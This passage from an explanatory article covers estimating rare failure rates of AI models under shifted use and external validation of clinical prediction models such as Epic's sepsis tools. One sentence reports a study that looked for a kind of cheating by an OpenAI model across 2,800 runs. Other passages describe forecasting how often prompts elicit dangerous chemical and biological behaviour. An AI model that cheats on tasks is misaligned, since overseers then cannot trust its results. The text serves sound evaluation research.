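The upper and lower bounds always differ by the untested share, which is 5 percentage points here. Another 10,000 tests on adult requests would make the 0.86% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this difference. Sampling error widens the range further. The 95% confidence interval for the adult rate was about 0.6% to 1.3%, so the overall range becomes 0.6% to 6.2%.

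Nobody expects the assistant to fail on every question about a child, but the tests don't show that it won't, so the developer should state this as an assumption.

### How much a reweighted test is worth

Overlap can also be poor without failing completely. Medication requests made up 10% of the test but make up 40% of the hospital's messages, so each one in the test has to count four times. Routine requests fell from 90% to 60%, so each one counts as two-thirds of a request. When a few cases carry large weights, chance results in those cases have a large effect on the estimate.

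The *effective sample size* describes this loss. It is roughly the number of tests, drawn directly from the target's mix, that would give the same precision. The usual formula squares the sum of the weights and divides by the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 9,000 × 2/3 + 1,000 × 4 = 10,000. Their squares add up to 9,000 × 4/9 + 1,000 × 16 = 20,000. Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 tests to 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000.

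Even this figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups, and here nearly all the failures are in the small, heavily weighted group. The standard error of the reweighted rate is about 0.18 percentage points, which the developer could have achieved by sampling about 2,700 requests from the hospital itself. If the test had contained only 100 medication requests, the formula would give an effective sample of about 600.

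### What a test with no failures allows

Suppose instead that the assistant had passed all 10,000 tests. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 10,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In general, after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

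*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the number of failures. At a rate of 0.03%, 10 million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

The rule requires tests that are independent and resemble the target setting. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives a lot of evidence about those prompts but much less about what patients will write. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure and that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

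A different mix of requests also weakens the bound. Because there were no failures in the test, we can rule out only combinations of failure rates at which we would expect more than about three. A 0.3% failure rate on medication requests would mean three expected failures among the 1,000 in the test, so the test can't exclude it. Since 40% of the hospital's messages are about medication, the upper bound on the overall failure rate there is 0.4 × 0.3%, or 0.12%. That is up to 12,000 failures in 10 million uses.

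Zeros like this are common in AI developers' reports. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. If the runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of this cheating.

Their own example shows that finding no failures can reveal little. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, the original and fine-tuned models typically both produced no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had.

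ALE needs far fewer runs. It reverses the change fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and keeps going in that direction until the failure is common enough to measure. It then uses those failures to estimate how often the failure occurs in the original and fine-tuned models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs. It requires the full word probabilities of both models, which outside testers of a commercial product usually don't have.

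The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs only one model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial replies that seem likely to end in the failure. Both methods reduce the computation needed to estimate a rare failure on prompts the tester already has. If none of those prompts are about children, the tester would learn nothing from either method about failures on that topic.

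### Forecasting failures from near misses

Evaluators can also learn about rare failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone asks 10,000 times, and some prompts come much closer to succeeding than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these differences in a small test to forecast how close the worst prompt in a large deployment would come to succeeding.

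For each test prompt, they estimated the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. They then fitted a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line forecasts the highest elicitation probability to expect among, say, 100,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line for many distributions but not all.

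The main experiments used generated prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested for these worst-prompt forecasts, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

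Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate gives the developer false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

The forecast covers only a larger number of the same kind of prompts. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but its data were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random. Nearly every prompt in the simulated deployment therefore had a paraphrase in the test.

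*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when these forecasts go wrong. It separates the assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the test data from the assumption that the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. In the paper's example, a dangerous type of prompt occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on the rare type, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can solve this problem.

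They also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the failure was a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk for all eleven models. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so a developer can get a bad forecast even when the setting doesn't change. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. But a developer who has already tested a model would have to change it and test it again.

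### Differences that nobody measured

Even if the test includes every recorded type of request, requests of the same type may be harder at the hospital than in the test. *Sensitivity analysis* is a way to calculate how large this unmeasured difference would have to be to change the decision.

Leave the children aside for a moment, and suppose the hospital will accept a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Let k be the number of times riskier a medication request is at the hospital than in the test. The overall rate is then

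0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% × k = 0.06% + 0.8% × k

which reaches 1.5% when k is 1.8. The developer can now ask the hospital's pharmacist whether its medication questions could be 1.8 times as risky as the test's. If half of them involve several medicines, as in the earlier example, k is 1.75, so the assistant would only just pass.

The same method works for the children. With k at 1, the overall rate stays within 1.5% as long as the assistant fails on no more than 13.7% of requests about children, nearly seven times its rate on adult medication requests. If k is 1.75, that limit falls to 2.3%, so the developer has to vary k and the failure rate for children together. The overall rate can also stay within its limit while a small group has a serious problem, and few hospitals would accept an assistant that fails on 13% of questions about children, whatever its overall rate.

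Choosing a plausible range for k is difficult, as is choosing the radius used to compute Felekis and colleagues' intervals. An analyst who can also specify the direction of the change gets an interval several times narrower, provided that direction is right.

In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) studied how large unmeasured differences usually are. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis, they tried to use the result at one site to predict the result at another. The prediction could use participants' recorded characteristics at both sites, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, but not the outcomes at the second site. They checked how often the actual result fell inside a 95% prediction interval.

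Even with reweighting by the recorded characteristics, the intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the differences between sites. This happened because reweighting made the estimates look more certain than they were.

For each pair, Jin and colleagues then measured the shift in recorded characteristics and the shift in results that remained after adjusting for them, both in standard deviations. The remaining shift was usually smaller, and it tended to be larger where the shift in characteristics was larger. So they built a new interval around the reweighted estimate, wide enough to allow for an unmeasured shift as large as the one in recorded characteristics. It contained the actual result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses and was much narrower than a worst-case interval.

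They explain this with a model in which the sites differ because of many small accidents. Such accidents affect measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally, so the size of one shift is a guide to the size of the other. The explanation fits laboratories that were all trying to run the same experiment, but the rule also held, with wider intervals than necessary, in a third dataset whose researchers had deliberately chosen diverse groups of participants.

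The researchers warn against using this method where someone has deliberately changed the procedure or matched the sites on recorded characteristics. Matching makes the observed shift zero by design, so it can't be used to estimate the shift in unrecorded characteristics. Giving a hospital assistant a new tool is a deliberate change of procedure. The shifts caused by people trying to get around a model's safety training aren't small random accidents either.

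Even where the rule applies, it may not help much with rare failures, because their standard deviation is several times the failure rate. In the developer's test, 10% of requests were about medication, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the hospital's 40% is exactly one standard deviation away. The rule would therefore add one standard deviation of the individual outcomes (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) to the reweighted failure rate of 0.86%. After accounting for request type, that standard deviation is about 5.3 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of about 6.2%.

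### When a bound is too wide to use

A range supports a decision if every value in it would lead to the same decision. Ignoring sampling error, the range for the hospital with children was 0.82% to 5.82%. If the hospital's limit is 0.5%, it can reject the assistant. If nurses check every reply and the hospital can tolerate errors in 10% of drafts, it can go ahead. If the limit is 1.5%, the hospital can't decide from this range, because the true rate could be above or below the limit.

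The developer should then find out what makes the range so wide. Here, the requests about children account for almost all of the width. If the developer tests 300 of them, chosen to resemble the hospital's, and finds no failures, the rule of three puts their failure rate below about 1%. The upper limit on the overall rate then falls from 5.82% to about 0.87%, before allowing for sampling error in the adult tests. Testing another 10,000 adult requests would narrow the range far less.

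Some bounds are too wide to rule out any failure rate. If a new tool could affect the reply to any request, the untested share is 100%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The more general of Felekis and colleagues' two intervals was also uninformative in some of their experiments.

Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can be too high if the failure is serious. A limit of 0.03% might be acceptable for clumsy wording, but not for wrong doses, where it would allow up to 3,000 in 10 million uses. Reducing that to 10 would require a failure rate of at most one in a million. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million independent tests without a failure to show this. It would be more practical to have a pharmacist approve every dose before the assistant sends it.

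## How clinical models have performed at new hospitals

Jalaldoust and colleagues knew what would happen at their third site because they had simulated it. Medicine has evidence on the same problem from real hospitals. Many hospitals run the same prediction model on different patients and eventually learn who fell ill, so researchers can compare the model's performance with the figures its developer published. Testing a finished prediction model on data from another place or time is called *external validation*. Most of these models only turn a patient's data into a score, so they are simpler than an AI assistant, but they have a much longer record.

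### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health care organisations, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

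Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Alerts are most useful when doctors haven't yet acted, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the 2,552 cases.

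The definition of sepsis had changed along with the hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Both changes may have affected the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

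Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much it matters which scores are counted. They assigned each of 77,582 Michigan hospital stays its highest score and varied only the point at which they stopped counting scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
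| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Before doctors had acted, its AUROC was slightly worse than guessing. Its positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis (4.9%), so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. The model has less data early in a stay, which may account for some of the drop.

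A developer who counted every score could have reported an AUROC of 0.87 at Michigan and concluded that the model did better there than at the hospitals where Epic built it.

The model also fell short of Epic's figures at other hospitals, by very different amounts. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained separate results for nine hospitals in one network, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of stays, had the two lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56), and the hospital with the least, at 4%, tied for the highest. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder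 to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so they count some patients twice, but this hardly matters for the comparison with Epic because none of the eleven results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

### The second version, tuned at every site

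Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Hospitals can tune the new version by adjusting its parameters to fit their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

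Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each switched to the updated model. To compare the sites fairly, they found each site's threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
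| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

By AUROC alone, the transfer looks successful. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01.

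But all four systems had tuned the model on their own patients before they switched it on, so the study tested the model only after local tuning. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without tuning. These AUROCs therefore don't support using the untuned model elsewhere.

Tuning also didn't make scores comparable across hospitals, so one hospital can't reuse another's threshold even when both have tuned the same model and both have a good AUROC. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. If Emory had used Michigan's 14, its staff would have received many more false alerts.

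The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If these patients count as missed, the model caught 42% of all cases at Michigan (60% of the remaining 70%) and 54% at Emory (60% of the remaining 90%). The gap comes from how quickly each hospital runs blood tests, not from the model.

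During the same period, the first version ran silently at all four systems. The new version beat it at every site on every measure. But the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the top of that range is slightly above Epic's original claim. So even a model that had failed all eleven earlier tests met its developer's figure in at least one system.

### Changing only the incidence

As with the urgent messages at two hospitals, positive predictive value falls when cases are rarer. The general formula is

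PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

where PPV is the positive predictive value. The top of the fraction is the share of patients who get a correct alert, and the bottom is the share who get any alert.

Consider 10,000 encounters in Oregon. With an incidence of 6.4%, 640 of them involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of these, or 384. It also flags 12% of the other 9,360, or 1,123. So 384 of 1,507 alerts are correct, or 25%. (The published figure is 26%; the difference is rounding.)

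If Oregon's incidence fell to MetroHealth's 1.8% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then among 10,000 patients the model would flag 108 of the 180 with sepsis and 1,178 of the 9,820 without it. Only one alert in twelve (8%) would be correct, compared with one in four at Oregon's actual incidence.

The actual share of correct alerts at MetroHealth was 20%, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there instead of 12%. This was still lower than Oregon's 26%, even though MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four. If a hospital compared two models using AUROCs from places with different rates of sepsis, it could choose the one whose alerts were more often wrong.

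The formula is exact, but it predicts the target's result only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston and reported results by age. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and in 7.0% of stays by patients over 69. Among the younger patients, sensitivity was 35%, specificity was 99.2%, and 23% of alerts were correct. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for the older patients, 77% of their alerts would be correct according to the formula.

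The true figure was 14%. At the same threshold, the model flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the younger ones. Hospital patients over 69 tend to have other conditions, which may raise the score even without an infection. A hospital with an older population would have expected a large improvement based on the incidence adjustment, but the alerts got worse.

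### Per stay or per prediction

The Boston study also offers a look at the untuned model. Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic ships to everyone, in silent mode, so its scores couldn't influence how staff treated patients. They covered 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, and applied the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends as a starting point. (That is far above the 14 that Michigan needed for 60% sensitivity and below the thresholds of the other three systems.)

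They calculated the AUROC in two ways. The usual way gives each stay one score, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, at the top of Epic's own range, without any tuning.

The other way measures performance as staff experience it over the course of a stay. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. Averaging the results gave an AUROC of 0.62. Positive predictive value was about 4% per prediction, compared with 14.5% per stay, which means 24 false alerts for every correct one instead of 6.

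Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. It chooses which score to evaluate by looking back from the onset of sepsis, which clinicians cannot do during the stay, and it ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay of a patient with sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so they have fewer chances to trigger a false alert. A weakness of the per-prediction method is that its results depend on how far ahead the researchers choose to look.

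The drop in AUROC was smaller in the four-system study, where Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. Their models were tuned and they calculated AUROC differently, so 0.62 shouldn't be taken as typical. The two studies' results for alerts were much closer. In Wong and colleagues' study, 3% to 5% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, compared with 4% in Boston.

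Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for hours to reduce interruptions for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The model's weights were unchanged, but the surrounding software handled its scores differently, so an early false alert in a patient who later developed sepsis could suppress a useful one.

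### The wider record

Patel and colleagues also pooled the outside tests of Epic's other prediction tools. In all, they found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
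| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

All five averages are below Epic's figures, by amounts ranging from 0.01 to 0.15. Some of the lowest individual results come from unusual groups. The 0.51 for readmission, for example, is from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital. That result doesn't show that the model is poor in general, but a clinic that treats such patients would still need to know about it.

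Reported losses have been smaller in medical imaging. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning on scans and X-rays. Of these, 77 allowed a comparison between performance on the developers' own data and performance on outside data. Performance was 6% lower on outside data on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The loss was 10% or less in 60 studies, so roughly one in five lost more than that. These percentages mix several measures of performance, which makes the average hard to interpret, but the spread is informative.

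Performance fell further for models of cardiovascular disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 of them. Their median c-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on outside data. Guessing gives 0.5, so the median advantage over guessing fell by almost half.

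About a third of this drop came from differences in the patients rather than from the models. The outside data came from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble one another, and it is harder to rank people by risk when their risks are similar. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patient characteristics, the median rose to 0.68.

A *prediction interval* can show how much a model's performance varies between sites, which a pooled average can hide. It gives the range where the result at one more site is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the average. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients covering 16 countries, and the pooled c-statistic was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87.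 At the next hospital, the model could therefore rank patients by risk very well or not much better than chance.

The model's calibration varied even more. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted, so it tended to overestimate risk. The prediction interval for a new group ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital planning its intensive care beds with this model could have prepared for about four times as many deaths as occurred, or for about half as many. Correcting for the average error would not have helped much, because it would have pushed the estimate in the wrong direction at some hospitals.

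*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913. The confidence interval was 0.887 to 0.933, but the prediction interval was much wider, from 0.660 to 0.983. The first version of Epic's model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, just below the prediction interval.

Even this wide interval may be too optimistic about new hospitals, because most of the 34 studies tested a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it. Many studies also drew on the same few public databases, and nine used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study for each family of public data, 22 remained and the prediction interval barely changed (0.683 to 0.985), so the reuse of data doesn't explain why the results differ so much.

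Many fields have little evidence on how models perform at new hospitals. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from voice, gait, brain scans and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%, suspiciously far above the 80% to 84% that specialist doctors achieve. Only 20 studies tested a model on a different group of people from the one used to build it. Internal and external results could be compared in ten cases, and performance fell on the new group in eight of them. The review favoured frequently cited studies, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

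### Models that kept their performance

Some models transfer well. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) examined one that predicts whether a patient hospitalised with heart failure will die within a year. It uses 11 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they have cancer. The data covered 14,857 patients at 90 hospitals in Ontario, in two periods several years apart. In a companion paper, the researchers had found that the model's discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) held up well across both hospitals and time.

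To find out why, the 2017 study tested whether allowing the effect of each fact to differ between hospitals fitted the data better. The test worked for nine of the 11 facts, and of those, only a low sodium level had an effect that clearly varied between hospitals. Between the two periods, only the effect of liver cirrhosis changed. Being older or having dementia raised the risk of death by much the same factor everywhere, so the model could rank patients correctly at a hospital whose data had not been used to build it.

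The overall level of risk varied between hospitals. For a patient with average measurements and none of the listed conditions, the chance of dying within a year was between 17% and 29% at 95% of the hospitals. A model that ignored the hospital would put this patient's risk at about 22% everywhere, which would be too high at some hospitals and too low at others, even though the ranking of patients was right. The odds of death also fell by 11% between the two periods.

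Conditions for transfer were unusually good in the Ontario study because all the hospitals were in one province and trained nurses had extracted the data from the medical records by hand. But Epic's model uses whatever data each hospital's staff enter. The Ontario result shows that a model can keep its discrimination across 90 hospitals, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals that record data differently.

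Van Calster and colleagues report that several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer performed well when tested at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model did somewhat better at specialist cancer centres, where the c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, than at other centres, where they ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The patients differed considerably, with malignant tumours in 26% of those at the cancer centres and 10% of those elsewhere.

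Some of Epic's models have performed about as well at new hospitals as Epic reported. Patel and colleagues list an outside test of its model for predicting deaths in intensive care, which had an AUROC of 0.89 on 63,775 Mayo Clinic patients, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.90. The readmission model scored 0.76 at one hospital in North Carolina, compared with Epic's 0.73. The Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will soon need intensive care or die, matched Epic's figure almost exactly on average. However, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single system, so a hospital in that system could not have relied on the average.

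### Results that never appeared

All these figures come from published tests. A team that gets a poor result at a second hospital may not write it up, or a journal may reject it. Kelly and colleagues suspected this in radiology, where nearly all the published models performed well both inside and outside their home institution. Patel and colleagues raise the same possibility for Epic's tools. They also excluded studies that did not report an AUROC, which may have removed more bad results than good ones.

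Some journals have tried to raise standards by requiring every paper about a new model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues think this may backfire, because developers can satisfy the requirement by reporting the one outside setting where their model did well.

Statistical tests for missing studies need a lot of data, so Lee and colleagues could apply one to only nine of their 34 studies. They found no sign of missing studies, but they say some could still be missing.

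Selective publication can hide most of the variation between hospitals even when it moves the average only a little. The first version of Epic's model had an average AUROC of 0.65 across the nine hospitals that used it, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. If only the five best hospitals had published their results, the average would have risen to 0.70, but the range would have shrunk to between 0.69 and 0.72, and readers would have concluded that the model performs about equally well everywhere.

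For a famous commercial product, the published losses in performance might also be too large, because a paper showing that a model used at hundreds of hospitals doesn't work will attract more attention than one that confirms the vendor's claims. It is hard to say whether this effect outweighs the opposite bias for Epic's sepsis model. For the average academic model, whose developers usually run the tests themselves, the published losses are more likely to be too small than too large.

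### Predicting the next hospital from the last one

These studies give reason to expect a model to lose some performance when it moves to a new hospital. Performance fell in eight of the ten Parkinson's comparisons and for the typical cardiovascular model. Average performance also fell in radiology and for all five Epic tools that Patel and colleagues pooled. The studies are much less useful for predicting how large the loss will be at a particular hospital, since in radiology alone the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

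A single outside test also does not establish how a model will perform at other hospitals. Across the nine hospitals in the network that used the first version of Epic's model, the AUROCs of any two hospitals differed by 0.08 on average, while the average AUROC was only 0.15 better than guessing. Two unrelated hospitals could easily differ more, since these nine belonged to the same network and ran the same model. Van Calster and colleagues say that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring but would not guarantee good performance at the next one.

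The usefulness of a past result also depends on which metric the next hospital needs. Discrimination tends to hold up better than calibration when a model moves to a new hospital, as it did in Ontario. Thresholds and positive predictive values can differ by a factor of two or more, as they did among the four systems that had tuned Epic's second version. Most of the studies report AUROC, but the staff who answer the alerts care mainly about how many of them are false. A hospital that read only MetroHealth's results would know that the model had an AUROC of 0.92 there and needed a threshold of 35. If the new hospital's patients resembled Michigan's, it would miss more than 40% of the sepsis cases at that threshold, even without counting the patients who fell ill before their first blood test.

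## Why performance falls and how a hospital can check first

Even if a hospital can't use other hospitals' results to predict how much performance a model will lose, it can find out why models did worse at those hospitals and check for the same causes. Some causes need only a small correction to the model's output, while others are a reason not to use the model at all.

### Different patients

A model can lose discrimination simply because the new hospital's patients are harder to tell apart. Wong and colleagues' study of Epic's second sepsis model found the highest AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. AUROCs were lower at Oregon and Michigan, where the shares were 44% and 39%. A patient who develops sepsis after a week in hospital is harder to distinguish from the other inpatients, who are also ill, than someone with an infection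 is from the other people in a waiting room. However, Michigan and Oregon also treat more complex cases in general, and four sites are too few to separate this explanation from others.

The same thing can happen within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate, a blood measurement, had a consistent link in all nine services. Significance also depends on how many patients a service has, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Still, simple scores with fixed rules got worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in services where the scores' variables were less strongly linked to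 sepsis, while machine learning models held up better.

### Different measurements

The same recorded variable can mean different things at two hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, and much of this variation came from the clinicians. Those who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A "no" in the record could therefore mean that the patient wasn't using it or that the clinician hadn't asked properly.

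A "no" in a patient's record can mean that staff checked for a condition and didn't find it, or that nobody checked. A model trained on records where "no" has one of these meanings will make errors on records where it has the other. More careful measurement at the new hospital can therefore make predictions worse.

The type of difference in measurement affects which performance metric gets worse. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) simulated a model with one input and changed how users measured it after validation. When the new measurements were all too high by the same amount, the predicted risks were too high, but AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, barely changed. Random errors worsened the ranking more. Across all the scenarios, AUROC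 fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58.

### Cues that exist only at one hospital

Image models can pick up information other than signs of disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays, and it had an AUROC of 0.78. They also trained models that used the image to identify the scanner almost perfectly and to predict fairly well whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Both the scanner and the order's priority are related to how likely a fracture is. A model given only hospital process variables like these, and no image, had an AUROC of 0.89.

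To find out what information the fracture model was using, the researchers kept the 207 test images with fractures and varied the images without fractures used for comparison. Matching the two groups on age and sex left the AUROC at 0.76. Also matching on other patient facts, such as weight for height, pain and a recent fall, reduced it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner and the order's priority, it dropped to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

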